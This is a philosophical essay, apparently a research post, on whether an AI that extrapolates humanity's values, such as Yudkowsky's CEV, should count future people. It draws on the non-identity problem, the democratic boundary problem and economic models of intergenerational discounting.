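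In his last work on the subject, published in 2017, Parfit proposed judging an outcome both by how much it benefits people in total and by how much it benefits each person. He offered this as only one principle among others. An AI cannot use it to determine how many people there should be until somebody specifies how to balance total benefit against benefit to each person.

Other philosophers think identity makes some difference. Jeff McMahan holds that it is good to bring about better lives, whoever lives them, but better still to benefit particular people. On that view, the government should keep the pregnancy programme unless the alternative prevented considerably more disability. In an extrapolation, the same view would let living people give some extra weight to their own interests without ignoring those of their successors.

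Under the No-Difference View, future people's wellbeing counts fully, but the view does not give them direct weight because it concerns how good outcomes are, not who should choose them. If living people's extrapolated volitions included this view, indirect weight would be enough. If those volitions included the view but favoured living people in practice, a representative for the unborn might improve the result, though only as a means to better outcomes.

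In *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2019) surveyed 763 readers of the online magazine *Aeon*. They asked whether to reduce birth defects caused by the Zika virus by controlling mosquitoes, which would protect particular children, or by providing contraception, which would lead to different children being born later. Most respondents preferred mosquito control, but 66% of those who did said that the children's identity had not influenced their choice. In another question, respondents mostly judged it wrong, harmful and blameworthy to lower future people's quality of life, even if no specific person ended up worse off.

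Half of these readers had a graduate degree, so they are hardly typical, and the researchers suspected that some had misunderstood the problem. Extrapolation should remove such misunderstandings, but nobody knows whether readers would then make the same judgement. Official practice is not consistent either. *Acting on the Voicelessness Challenge to Democratic Deliberation*, published in 2026, observes that health policymakers count children who do not yet exist when they value malaria bednets but not when they value family planning.

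### A minimum that everyone is owed

Other philosophers accept that wrongdoing requires a victim but reject the third claim, that a choice is bad for people only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been. They say that a choice can harm people by causing them to live below some decent level, and so worse off than they ought to be, even if they would otherwise never have lived. David Velleman, for example, argues that a child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances, and that being born to a 14-year-old mother isn't good enough.

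Parfit objects that the child would waive this right. Most people with lives worth living would agree to give up a claim to a better start in exchange for existing at all. Rendall answers with a story by Gregory Kavka in which a couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child's life is hard but worth living, and the child might have consented if it could have bargained beforehand. That consent would not make the bargain fair, because the couple would have used their control over the child's existence to extort excessive terms. Someone who sells water at ruinous prices in a drought does much the same, even though the buyer is better off for buying it.

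A minimum also leaves much unprotected. In another of Kavka's examples, a pill taken before sex increases pleasure but causes the resulting child to lack a thumb. The child still has a decent life, so the parents don't violate any sensible minimum. Rendall therefore adds a second duty, to leave future people their fair share as well as enough. In the earlier example of 100 units of a resource, the living kept 67 and left 33 to the next generation. A minimum might permit that if 33 were enough for a decent life, but a duty of fairness might forbid it.

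Turning a minimum into a target for an AI would be harder than it sounds. One obvious target, the proportion of people who reach the minimum, could be raised by creating new people instead of helping existing ones. Rendall imagines a parent with two healthy children and two severely disabled ones, who gets a large raise. Spending it on care could bring one disabled child up to a decent life, so that three out of four reached the minimum. Having five more healthy children instead would raise the proportion to seven out of nine, but it would be an appalling way to treat the child who needs care. Rendall avoids this by giving existing people priority over the creation of new ones.

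A guaranteed minimum would limit what the AI may do to future people, but it would give them no direct or indirect weight in the choice. It would protect them even if living people didn't care about them, but the designers would have to write it into the first version of the AI, and Yudkowsky refuses to write in rights of any kind. Rendall's argument about exploitation gives some support to direct weight, since the wrong in exploitation lies in one side's power to set the terms. But the remedy for taking more than a fair share is to give back the excess, and future people could receive their share of resources without having a say in the decision.

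### Whoever occupies the position

Rahul Kumar offers an argument that better fits a claim to be counted. It draws on the contractualism of T. M. Scanlon, who holds that we act wrongly when we break principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *Risking Future Generations* (Kumar 2018) applies this to another of Parfit's cases, in which a community buries nuclear waste to live somewhat better over the next century. Many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation, and thousands of people born afterwards contract a disease that kills them at about 40. Their lives are worth living, and they would not have existed under a safer policy.

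Kumar argues that the community wrongs future people by adopting the policy, and would wrong them even if the earthquake never came. A driver who speeds past a child on a bicycle wrongs the child without touching her. To decide what drivers may do, we ask what anyone in the child's position has reason to want, such as protection from injury, rather than consulting this particular child. We can ask the same question about a person living near the waste centuries from now, without knowing who that will be. Whoever ends up living there can then say that the community wronged them in particular. Herstein (2009) points out that legal rights work similarly, because general norms confer them on whoever meets a description.

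Kumar also replies to the idea that future people would waive their claim. They may be unable to regret a policy without which they would not exist, but for Kumar their claim depends on how the community regarded future people when it made the decision, given the information it had. If it accepted their early deaths for the sake of a small benefit to itself, they can blame it and still be glad to be alive. The reasons Kumar attributes to the position do not include an interest in coming to exist. A representative who followed this account would ask what people need once they exist, and would not campaign for any particular people to be born.

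Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, asks whose reasons these are. If they belong to a type, "future person", then contractualists are no longer talking about what people owe to one another, because a type is not a person. If they belong to the actual person, it is odd to credit her with an objection she doesn't share. Martin imagines two treatments for a painful disease, an effective one that costs a lot and a cheaper one that helps less. Each suits only patients with certain medical characteristics. "Future patients" would do better if the health service chose the effective treatment, but a patient suited only to the cheaper one would then get nothing. It would be absurd to tell her that choosing the cheaper treatment wronged her.

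A defender could say that we don't know which patients are which, so we should reason from the position of someone who might be either. Martin accepts this for the patients, because there is a real person who, for all we know, could end up in either programme. But there is no such person who could end up in either the depleted world or the conserved one. In a related objection, Katz argues that contractualists may be right to ignore who will exist when they judge whether an act is permissible, but that whether the act wrongs the resulting person depends on the reasons this person actually has.

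These objections weaken a complaint about a lower standard of living more than they weaken a claim to be counted. Martin's second argument concerns comparative reasons, which rest on the claim that people of a certain type would have done better under another policy. The woman born in 2110 can complain that nobody asked whether the procedure was justifiable to people in her position, and she can do so without comparing her world to one in which she doesn't exist. That reason is her own, and it holds however she came to exist. The objection about types is harder to answer, because when the designers choose the base, there is still no particular person to whom they owe a justification.

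Kumar's answer supports direct weight more than any of the others. If designers owe a justification to whoever lives later, they have a reason to include those people's position in the procedure, perhaps through a guardian who speaks for it. But they might also meet the demand by considering that position carefully and then extrapolating only the values of the living, if they could defend that choice to whoever lives later. Even a sound claim to be counted would not determine how large a share future people should get. Kumar holds that our obligations to future people are as strict as those we owe each other. Floris (2026) notes that philosophers often assume this equality and have seldom examined its basis.

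### Concern for whoever will live

Caspar Hare's answer starts with the people who care for others. Räsänen, who defends it, retells Hare's story of Tess, a safety officer who makes drivers wear seat belts. A year later, injuries from car accidents are less severe. A critic objects that Tess has made things worse for that year's victims, because most would have avoided their crashes if they had not spent five seconds fumbling with a belt. The critic is right about those individuals, but Tess's job was to make things better for accident victims, whoever they turned out to be. Philosophers call this concern *de dicto*, meaning that it attaches to a description rather than a particular person. Parents can have it for "my child" before they have conceived anyone, and the young mother fails to show it.

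Boonin finds Tess's job ambiguous. She might be trying to reduce the harm that accidents do, or to ensure that whoever has an accident is healthy afterwards. She could achieve the second aim by steering accidents towards athletes. Only the second aim resembles the choice between two possible children, and Boonin thinks Tess plainly shouldn't pursue it. He adds the case of a new doctor with twice as many prospective patients as places. A doctor who wanted "my patients" to be as healthy as possible would turn away the sick.

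Räsänen replies that the doctor is offering a benefit, whereas choosing between possible children is more like protecting someone from harm. In Räsänen's example, an official must send infected water to one of two districts. Victims' health would fall from 100 to 90 in the rich district and from 80 to 75 in the poor one. Räsänen would choose the rich district, where the victims would end up healthier despite losing more. Most people would probably agree, but perhaps because the poor already have less. That is a reason to spare those particular people, and it wouldn't show that we should care only about how healthy the victims end up.

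The ambiguity would matter a lot for an AI. If living people wanted it to make life good for whoever comes next, the AI could improve the world that future people inherit, or it could arrange for people with robust health and modest wishes to be born. Both would satisfy that request, but many parents would see only the first as a kindness to their descendants.

Hare's answer supports indirect weight, because the concern belongs to living people and works through what they want. He also argues that living people would be inconsistent if they lacked this concern. *Personal Concern and Chains of Counterparts* (2011), a blog post on a book Hare was then writing, reports his claim that minimal decency leads to general benevolence. Minimal decency means preferring an outcome that is better for some people and worse for none. Hare argues that if preferences must also be transitive, so that someone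 who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C, a decent person must prefer one world to another whenever we can pair the inhabitants of the two worlds so that some in the first do better than their counterparts and none does worse. This would hold even if the two worlds contained different people.

If Hare is right, extrapolation would tend to produce concern for future people, because it is meant to remove inconsistencies of this kind. But the pairing requires equal numbers, and it doesn't settle cases where future people gain and the living lose, such as the depletion case.

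### Accepting that no one is wronged

David Boonin and David Heyd accept the first four claims and reject the fifth. Boonin would conclude that neither the girl nor the society that depletes its resources does anything wrong, as long as the resulting lives are worth living. He thinks we resist this conclusion because, in ordinary life, people who are badly off because of what we did are nearly always people we made worse off, and we habitually assume the same in this case, where it isn't true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Parfit's readers have had this distinction clearly in mind for decades and still think depletion is wrong. It also seems implausible that a policy is blameless merely because it changes when people are conceived.

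Heyd's reasons are more conceptual. He denies that we can compare a life with never existing, so bringing people into existence cannot make things worse for them, however dreadful their lives are. On his view, people whose existence is ours to decide have no moral standing in that decision. If this is right, contingent people have no claim to direct weight, and an AI that left them out would not wrong them. A choice can still wrong people whose existence does not depend on it. For example, someone who buries broken glass in a wood may injure a neighbour's child, even if the same act changes which children the culprit later has.

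If people have no claim on a choice that decides whether they exist, their interests can still have indirect weight but need not, since living people may care about their descendants even if they owe them nothing. Carey (2022) argues in *Circumventing the Non-identity Problem* that duties to living people would require outcomes much like those required by duties to future people. That would make the indirect weight more dependable, because living people would be owed the protection of future generations and could each demand it.

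The hardest case for acceptance is the willing slave, described in *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship* (2026) as someone bred to love unpaid labour. This person would not complain, and is probably better off existing that way than not existing. The paper still counts the slave as a victim of injustice, and concludes that any theory which implies otherwise is mistaken. A living majority that wanted servants could ask a powerful AI to create contented ones, and the arrangement would be unfair even if the servants were grateful and had no better alternative.

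## How can votes be counted when the result decides who the voters are?

If future people are to have votes, the AI needs a list of voters before it can count. But different outcomes lead to different births, so the list depends on the result of the count.

Some notation makes the difficulty exact. Let L be the living and f the rule that turns an extrapolation base into an outcome, so that a base of only the living gives f(L). Let N(p) be the people whom outcome p would bring into existence. To count them along with the living, the AI has to find an outcome p for which

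p = f(L + N(p)).

An outcome is self-consistent if the rule would still choose it after including the people it creates among the voters. There can be one such outcome, several or none.

### Earth or the planets

Suppose that the AI decides by simple majority between two outcomes. In A, humanity stays on Earth, and in B, it settles other planets. Of the 8 billion people alive, 5 billion prefer A and 3 billion prefer B. If A is chosen, 10 billion people will be born who grow up on Earth and prefer A. If B is chosen, 30 billion settlers will be born who prefer B, none of whom would have been born under A.

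If only the living count, A wins by 5 to 3. If the AI adds the people A would create, A wins by 15 to 3. If it adds the settlers instead, B wins by 33 to 5. That makes both outcomes self-consistent, so telling the AI to pick the self-consistent one doesn't help.

The designers could count everyone who would exist under either outcome. B then wins 33 to 15, mostly because it creates more people. Under this rule, anybody could win by proposing a future with enough supporters in it. The designers could instead count only people who will exist whatever the AI does. In this example, those are the people already alive, so A wins and future people have no votes.

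Now suppose that people tend to want what they don't have. The 10 billion who grew up on Earth wish that humanity had gone to the planets, and the 30 billion settlers wish that it had stayed at home. Neither group would exist in the world it prefers, but people can wish that history had gone differently without thinking about their own births. If the AI leans towards A and counts A's people, B wins by 13 billion votes to 5 billion. If it then switches to B and counts the settlers, A wins by 35 billion to 3 billion, so neither outcome is self-consistent.

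| People counted | Newcomers prefer their own world (A–B) | Newcomers prefer the other world (A–B) |
|---|---|---|
| The living | 5–3, A wins | 5–3, A wins |
| The living and those A creates | 15–3, A wins | 5–13, B wins |
| The living and those B creates | 5–33, B wins | 35–3, A wins |
| The living and everyone possible | 15–33, B wins | 35–13, A wins |

In the reversed case, counting every possible person does give an answer, but an odd one. A wins on the votes of 30 billion settlers who will never exist, while most of the people who live under A would have voted for B.

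Real populations would be less unanimous. If a share s of the settlers approve of B, then B gets 3 + 30s billion votes against 5 + 30(1 − s) billion, so it is self-consistent when s is above about 53%. A needs the approval of just over 40% of its 10 billion new people, because the living already favour it by 2 billion votes. As the new population grows, both thresholds approach 50% and the preferences of the living matter less.

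### The order-of-evaluation problem

Yudkowsky noticed a version of this circle in 2004. Under CEV, the AI would look ahead for things people will predictably come to regret, but its own actions would be among the main forces shaping that future. He wrote that he was still pondering this "order-of-evaluation problem", the question of what the AI should work out first to avoid an infinite recursion, and the essay leaves it unsolved. The problem arises even when the base contains only living people, because the AI's actions will influence what they come to want. Adding future people makes it harder, because the AI's choice then also affects who is in the base.

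Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky says that evaluation cannot be recursive but can "iterate into a steady state". Someone can't define wisdom by asking what definition they would choose if they were wiser, because "wiser" isn't defined yet. But they can ask what definition they would choose if they knew more, then what definition that wiser self would choose, and continue until the answer stops changing.

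In the first example, an AI that worked this way would start with the living and get A, add A's people and get A again, and stop. That answer is definite, but the AI would have reached it without consulting the settlers, and if it had started from B it would have stopped at B. In the reversed example it would never stop, because A leads to B and B leads back to A. Yudkowsky would let the AI try one alternative order of evaluation if the first produced nothing coherent, and then give up. Giving up is safer than guessing, but it doesn't entirely remove the circularity, because people will also be born into a world where the AI has shut itself down, and they too might have preferred A or B.

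If there are several stable endpoints, Yudkowsky imagines the AI surveying them to see whether one obviously stands out, perhaps by extrapolating what humane philosophers would think of them. If none does, he is content with any that is a nice place to live. That is reasonable if the endpoints are about equally good, but philosophers who grew up on Earth and philosophers who grew up among the settlers might disagree about whether they are.

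CEV gives extra weight to wishes that people hold strongly and clearly, unlike a majority vote. The result is still circular, because the total strength of a wish depends on whose wishes the AI adds up. Suppose the settlers care only a tenth as much as everyone else. Together they have the weight of 3 billion people, and B still wins by 6 to 5 when the AI includes them, so both outcomes remain self-consistent.

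Requiring volitions to agree creates a further difficulty. Only 62.5% of the living prefer A, which is too little agreement, so the AI might not act. But if the AI counted A's people, about 83% of the base would support A, and if it counted the settlers, about 87% would support B. Either outcome would produce the agreement needed to justify it.

### Who is affected by a decision?

Political theorists face the same problem when they ask who belongs to "the people" in a democracy, and they call it the boundary problem. A popular answer is the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should have some influence over it. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (2018), supports it with the example of Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen. Swedes chose the site through their parliament, while the Danes, who would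 have borne most of the burden of a serious accident, had hardly any say.

Frederick Whelan objected in 1983 that somebody must first decide who is affected. If that decision also needs a democratic vote, somebody must decide who takes part in that vote, and so on without end. Arrhenius replies that there is no reason to settle this by vote. Who is affected depends on what the options would do to people and on which effects matter, and we can investigate both. This answers Whelan, but it doesn't help with the settlers, because even if an AI could predict the effects of every option perfectly, a different set of people would exist under each.

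Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that we often can't tell whom a decision affects until we have made it, as Lagerspetz recounts in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015). Suppose a town is choosing between a road through one district and a road through another. If only the people the decision actually affects may vote, the result determines which district was entitled to vote. Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He accepted that, in principle, this would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything.

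Lagerspetz objects that a principle with this result can no longer draw boundaries, which is what people wanted it for. Goodin sees no harm in including too many voters, because people with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz answers that real voters have prejudices and trivial interests, so a large unaffected group could easily overrule a small affected one. Including everyone who might ever exist would make this problem worse. In the first example, the 30 billion settlers all favour the outcome that would create them, so their votes don't cancel out.

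David Miller makes a similar charge of circularity, and Arrhenius has a good reply in the case of people who exist whatever we decide. Suppose one policy benefits group X by 10 units and harms group Y by 10, while another benefits X by 5 and leaves Y unchanged. Miller would say that Y is affected only if the first policy wins. Arrhenius says Y has 10 units at stake either way, because a stake is the difference between the possible outcomes, which we can calculate before anyone chooses. But if the members of Y would exist only under the first policy, they would score −10 under that policy and have no score under the other, so it isn't clear how to calculate the difference.

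Theorists disagree about whether the principle covers future people. Lagerspetz excludes them because they can't act politically now or authorise anyone to speak for them. Appointing a representative for them might improve our decisions, but on this view they have no right to one. Others, including Heyward (2008), have discussed the principle as a reason for democrats to care about later generations. *Why Democrats Should Be Committed to Future Generations* (Fritsch 2023) cites that work but objects that extending the principle over time makes people's agreement merely hypothetical.

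Fritsch suggests that generations should take turns instead. A democratic majority must not rig the next election because it accepts that other people may govern after it, and Fritsch argues that the same commitment applies between generations. Taking turns avoids the circle because nobody has to vote before they are born. But a generation with a very powerful AI could choose its successors, much as a governing party redraws constituencies to choose its voters. It could also settle so much during its turn that later generations would have little left to decide.

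### Counting interests instead of votes

Perhaps the AI could avoid the trouble by asking what would be good for people instead of what they would vote for. Tännsjö tests this idea in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* (2007), using a case much like the choice between Earth and the planets. One policy would lead to 10 billion very happy people, and another to 11 billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. Whichever policy we adopt, representatives of the people it creates will report that they are glad of it. If every possible person has a representative with one vote, the 11 billion outvote the 10 billion. Both results seem wrong to Tännsjö, who then considers giving more votes to people with more at stake.

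In a chapter of *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), edited by Bowman, Arrhenius imagines that each possible person has a "guardian angel" who votes for whatever is best for that person, with a weight equal to the person's stake. The result then depends on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing.

If it can, a contingent person's stake is the whole value of their life. Suppose the lives of the 10 billion people on Earth are worth 90 units each, the settlers' lives are worth 10 each, and every living person has 10 units at stake. In billions of units, A gets 50 from the living and 900 from the people it would create, while B gets 30 and 300. A wins 950 to 330. This removes the circularity, because the list of possible people and their stakes are the same whichever outcome the AI is considering.

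This method has serious drawbacks, though. The living have only about 6% of the total weight, and with 100 billion settlers instead of 30 billion, B would win by 1,030 to 950. Arrhenius's chapter shows that the method always ranks outcomes by total wellbeing, so it leads to Parfit's repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö accepts that conclusion but expects many people to reject it. Anyone who rejects it has little reason to let guardian angels decide the question.

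If existing cannot be better or worse for someone than never existing, contingent people have nothing at stake and their angels may as well abstain. The people who exist either way then decide. Arrhenius concludes that, in practice, present people are likely to rule the world.

This second method can produce a circle of its own, because it compares outcomes two at a time and counts only people who exist under both, so the voters can change from pair to pair. Suppose the living are indifferent between three outcomes, X, Y and Z. One group of future people would exist only under X and Y and would do better under X. Another would exist only under Y and Z and would do better under Y. A third would exist only under Z and X and would do better under Z. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The AI could avoid this by counting only people who exist under every available outcome, but hardly anyone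 born several generations from now would qualify.

Other weightings have the same problem with population size. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca to give everyone an equal amount of voting power to spread over different decisions as they like. If each possible person received such an allowance, the people in an outcome with three times the population would still have three times as much voting power in total.

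Counting interests also requires somebody to choose a measure of what is good for people. In *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Iñigo González-Ricoy points out that we know little about future people's interests, which will probably vary between generations and conflict within each one. The result about guardian angels holds whether wellbeing consists of good experiences, satisfied desires or a list of things that are good for anyone, but these measures can favour different outcomes. If the designers chose satisfied desires, an outcome could gain weight by producing people with strong desires that were easy to satisfy. If they chose a list, they would be specifying values for everyone, which CEV tries to avoid. If they left the choice to the base, they would again need to know who was in it. Counting interests therefore avoids the circle only if the designers are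 willing to settle a large part of ethics beforehand.

### What approval is worth as evidence

Tännsjö concludes that the present generation should make decisions about the distant future by trying to find the morally right answer, not by adding up interests, and that democracy can help because many people may judge better than one. This argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if voters are on average more likely than not to be right, adding voters makes a correct majority more likely. On this view, votes matter as evidence of the right answer, so people who have no claim to a vote might still be worth consulting if the AI could predict what they would think of the world it was about to make for them.

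Future people's approval of an outcome is stronger evidence that it is good if they would probably have disapproved of a bad one. Suppose an outcome is equally likely to be good or bad, and people would approve of a good one 95% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. Their predicted approval raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 83%. But an outcome shapes the tastes of the people who grow up in it. If that made them approve of a bad outcome 90% of the time, their approval would raise the chance only to 51%. Their disapproval would still lower it from 50% to 33%.

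Complaints from people shaped by an outcome therefore deserve more attention than their praise. Self-consistency is more useful for rejecting outcomes than for choosing between them. It would probably rule out a world full of misery, whose inhabitants, as Tännsjö remarks, might well ask why we did this to them, but it would not rule out a mediocre world whose people had learned to like it.

The number of people who approve of an outcome is weaker evidence in its favor when their opinions share a source. If 101 voters form their opinions independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all copy one teacher who is right 60% of the time, the majority will also be right only 60% of the time. Thirty billion settlers who grew up in a world arranged by one AI might be more like the teacher's pupils than like independent voters. Even if each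 settler's welfare matters as much as anyone's, the number who approve of B is a poor reason to think that B is the better choice.

Extrapolation would make approval more informative. A settler who liked B only because of false stories about Earth would stop approving of it. Informed people might also stop envying the other world, which would resolve some versions of the reversed example. However, extrapolation would have to start from minds that B had already shaped. The selfish 80% in Yudkowsky's example might make sure that the other 20% grew up selfish, and if they succeeded, the AI would find sincere agreement and no sign that anything had gone wrong.

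People may also approve of a policy only because it led to their birth and they are glad to exist. But they would be equally glad of any other policy that had led to their birth, so their gladness is no evidence that this one was wise. Asking whether they would make the same choice for the people who come after them would reveal more.

The AI could also compare what each population thinks of the other's world. If most well-informed settlers thought that humanity should have stayed on Earth, and few well-informed people on Earth wished that it had left, that would be good evidence for A, because the settlers would be judging against the world that had formed them. But if each population understood both worlds and still preferred its own, polling more people wouldn't resolve the question. Living people couldn't resolve it by telling the AI to do whatever their descendants would want either,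 because A and B would both satisfy that instruction. They would need their own view about what kind of world and descendants to bring about.

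## Would living people's own concern for descendants be enough?

The circularity is much less of a problem if the AI extrapolates only living people's volitions, leaving future people to depend on what the living want for them. Arbital takes the same approach to mammals and the dead, expecting humanity's extrapolated volitions to protect or consult them if that is the right thing to do.

Applied to the unborn, this argument includes the prediction that people who knew more and had thought longer would care enough about their descendants to treat them well. This prediction doesn't depend on Arbital's theory of what "right" means. If it is true, a representative for the unborn would change very little. Giving the unborn direct weight makes a difference where living people's concern falls short, so its value depends on how likely and how large that shortfall is.

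### Interests inside other people's interests

Robert Goodin, who proposed giving a vote to everyone a decision might affect, described in a 1996 article on democracy and nature how interests can count indirectly. People who love a forest include its interests in their own, so a government that answers to those voters also protects the forest, even though the forest can't vote. Grandchildren are better placed than forests because far more people want them to do well.

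However, James Mill used this reasoning in 1820 to argue that a country could safely deny women the vote, because their fathers' or husbands' interests already included theirs. Many husbands loved their wives, but English law still gave a husband his wife's earnings. Husbands' affection didn't make the terms fair, because they gained from the unfairness. Living people have the same conflict of interest wherever they and their descendants could use the same resources.

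A second argument for relying on living people is that they need their successors. In one of Joseph Addison's essays, an old college fellow grumbles that we are always doing something for posterity, and that he would like to see posterity do something for us. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler replies, in effect, that it already does. He imagines that everyone becomes infertile, so that nobody else is ever born, though nobody dies early. Scheffler expects that people would lose heart in much of what they do. For example, a scientist working on a cure that will take 80 years to find would have no patients to find it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his view as the claim that many of our projects and attachments presuppose that there will be future people. In a 2018 book, Scheffler argued that such attachments give us reasons that don't depend on charity to care about future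 generations.

If Scheffler is right, extrapolating the values of even fairly self-centred people would probably rule out human extinction. But we can need successors and still leave them badly off, as long as they can carry on what we started. The need might also shrink if the AI greatly lengthened people's lives, because the scientist could then finish the work and treat living patients. Iason Gabriel's caution that such protection probably weakens with distance applies here too.

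### Rawls and the family line

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls based duties to later generations on concern for descendants, but he later abandoned this basis. Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society in an "original position", an imaginary meeting at which nobody knows their own place in it. To extend this across time, he had to decide who attends the meeting.

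Rawls decided against including every generation in the original position. He thought a gathering of everyone who will ever live, let alone everyone who could live, was too fantastic to guide our intuitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, for Rawls, questions of justice arise among people who can cooperate, and we cannot cooperate with earlier generations because they can benefit or harm us but we cannot benefit or harm them. He therefore made all the parties members of one generation and did not let them know which one.

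Whichever generation the parties in Rawls's original position belong to, they cannot change whether their ancestors saved for them, so if they cared only about themselves, they would save nothing. In 1971 Rawls avoided this problem by assuming that the parties care about their descendants, much as the head of a family does, and so want to save for them whether or not their own ancestors saved. To decide how much to save, the parties ask what they would feel entitled to claim from their own parents.

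The assumption fit poorly with the rest of Rawls's theory, in which the parties take no interest in one another, so that justice doesn't depend on people's affection for each other. Jane English objected in a 1977 article that Rawls didn't need it. He already assumed that everyone complies with the principles the parties choose. If that includes earlier generations, parties who choose to save nothing must accept that their predecessors saved nothing for them.

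Rawls came to agree, and in *Political Liberalism* (1993) he dropped the assumption that the parties care about their descendants. He instead required them to choose a savings principle that they would want all previous generations to have followed. The parties can then save for their descendants even if they are indifferent to them.

Both versions are only a partial precedent for a base of living people. In each, one generation deliberates on behalf of all the others, but Rawls's parties don't know whether they belong to a poor early generation or a rich late one. People alive at a snapshot know exactly when they live and what their ancestors left them. They could wish that people in 1900 had saved more and still decide to save nothing themselves. Rawls's later rule would influence them only if they already wanted to be fair to the people who come after them, and we can't assume that an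 extrapolation would show they do.

### How concern shrinks

Economists have studied what happens when each generation cares mainly about the next. Let w₀ be how well the living generation's own lives go, leaving aside its feelings about anyone else, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the same for the generations that follow. Each generation's welfare, U, also includes half the welfare of the next:

U₀ = w₀ + ½U₁, U₁ = w₁ + ½U₂, and so on.

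Substituting each equation into the one before gives

U₀ = w₀ + ½w₁ + ¼w₂ + ⅛w₃ + (1/16)w₄ + (1/32)w₅ + …

The fifth generation after the living therefore gets 1/32 of the weight that living people give to their own lives. Everyone in this chain cares about their children, and through them about their grandchildren, but a gain of one unit for the living still outweighs a loss of 31 units for the fifth generation.

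A planner might also give every generation direct weight, halving it each time, and so add up U₀ + ½U₁ + ¼U₂ and so on. The fifth generation's wellbeing then counts six times, once through each generation from the living to the fifth itself. Through the living it gets a weight of 1/32, as before. Through the first generation it gets ½ × 1/16, which is also 1/32, and each later generation adds another 1/32 in the same way. The total is 6/32, and in general the nth generation gets (n + 1)/2ⁿ.

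| Generation after the living | Weight through the living alone | Weight if every generation also counts directly |
|---|---|---|
| Living people | 1 | 1 |
| First | 1/2 | 2/2 |
| Second | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Third | 1/8 | 4/8 |
| Fifth | 1/32 | 6/32 |
| Tenth | 1/1,024 | 11/1,024 |

The sixfold increase is relative to the weight of the living. The fifth generation's share of the total weight only triples, from about 1.6% to 4.7%, because the generations around it gain too. Direct weight that halves with each generation also adds little for the tenth generation. One half is only an illustration, and experiments and surveys give a better idea of how much people care.

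### Two results about planners

*Inequality and Social Discounting* (Farhi and Werning, 2007) studies families in which parents care about their children and people's needs vary in ways that only they can observe. A planner who wants to help those in need must discourage others from pretending to be in need. One way is to reward people who ask for less today with more in the future, partly through their children. Over many generations, luck then makes families increasingly unequal. If the planner aims only at the first generation's welfare, the most efficient plan lets inequality grow without limit while everyone's consumption tends towards zero. The first generation loves its descendants, but it discounts the welfare of distant ones so heavily that it accepts this prospect in return for better insurance now.

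Farhi and Werning then gave future generations direct weight that was positive but shrank towards zero over time. A discount factor is the weight given to one generation relative to the one before, such as the half in the example above. The direct weight makes the planner's discount factor higher than the families'. With any such gap, the slide into misery stops and the economy can settle into a stable distribution.

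The slide depends on people being able to hide their needs. They couldn't hide them from an AI with a detailed model of every mind, so the alarming part of the result may not carry over to CEV. The difference in discount factors would remain even without hidden needs. Unless distant descendants are given direct weight, an efficient plan can still sacrifice them for quite small gains to the living, even if every parent is loving.

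Living people also disagree about how much the future matters. In *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, Feng and Ke (2018) asked how a planner could combine these views. They assumed the planner uses the same discount factor at every step, so that a plan that looks best today will still look best later.

Combining people's concern for descendants into one consistent plan is very hard if only living people count. Suppose Ann's discount factor is 0.5, so she gives each generation half the weight of the one before, and Ben's is 0.9. Averaging their weights gives the next generation 0.7 and the one after it 0.53, but a constant factor of 0.7 would give the second 0.49. Feng and Ke prove that, for almost any set of different constant discount factors, a planner who also uses a constant factor and agrees with the living whenever they are unanimous must adopt one person's preferences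 and ignore everyone else's. An AI that extrapolated only the living would have to do the same, unless it gave up the constant factor and accepted that it might later disagree with its own plans.

Feng and Ke avoid this problem by requiring the planner to follow a preference only when everyone in every generation shares it. The planner also may not ignore anyone from any generation. In their model, each person lives for one period, cares about later consumption but not past consumption, and has a child with the same tastes and patience. If everyone has the same tastes and the time horizon is long enough, the planner must be at least as patient in the long run as the least patient person. But usually no one's tastes can be expressed as a weighted sum of other people's, and the planner must then generally be more patient than the most patient person.

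Ben's family shows why. His own concern already gives his child's consumption 0.9 times the weight of his own. Any direct weight for the child raises this above 0.9, and other people's impatience can't offset the increase because their tastes are different from his. Since the planner uses one discount factor for everybody, that factor must be above 0.9. The fifth generation then gets more than 59% of the weight of the living, instead of about 3%. The direct weights needn't be very large. If everybody's own discount factor were 0.5, a planner could reach 0.9 for every generation by giving the next generation a direct weight of 0.4, the one after it 0.36, and so on, each 10% smaller than the last.

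Feng and Ke assume that future people should count when they forbid the planner to ignore anyone, so their theorem doesn't settle that question. Economists have long disagreed about it. Frank Ramsey, Arthur Pigou and Kenneth Arrow favoured counting later generations, while Otto Eckstein, Joe Bain and Stephen Marglin thought governments should act only on the preferences of people now alive. The theorem shows that the two positions have very different consequences, because someone who gives each generation a say and wants consistent plans can't also discount the future steeply. However, the model avoids the hardest problem for CEV by fixing the number of families in each generation, so the planner's choices don't affect who is born.

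### Are descendants counted twice?

Some economists, including Peter Hammond, James Mirrlees and Robin Boadway, would leave altruistic feelings out of the planner's calculation. Otherwise, a child with four doting grandparents counts once in its own right and again through each of them, while an orphan counts only once. The 6/32 in the earlier example seems open to the same objection, since only 1/32 comes from the fifth generation's direct weight, while 1/32 comes from the living and 4/32 from the four generations in between.

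Feng and Ke answer that there are reasons to respect how living people regard the future, but that future people may see it differently and the decisions will affect them. A planner who considered only the present generation's feelings would miss this. CEV makes the answer easier to accept, because it starts from what people want and not only from how well their lives go. A mother's wish for her daughter to prosper is one of the mother's own wishes. If the daughter later votes for the same thing, her vote expresses her own wish, and nobody considers this double counting.

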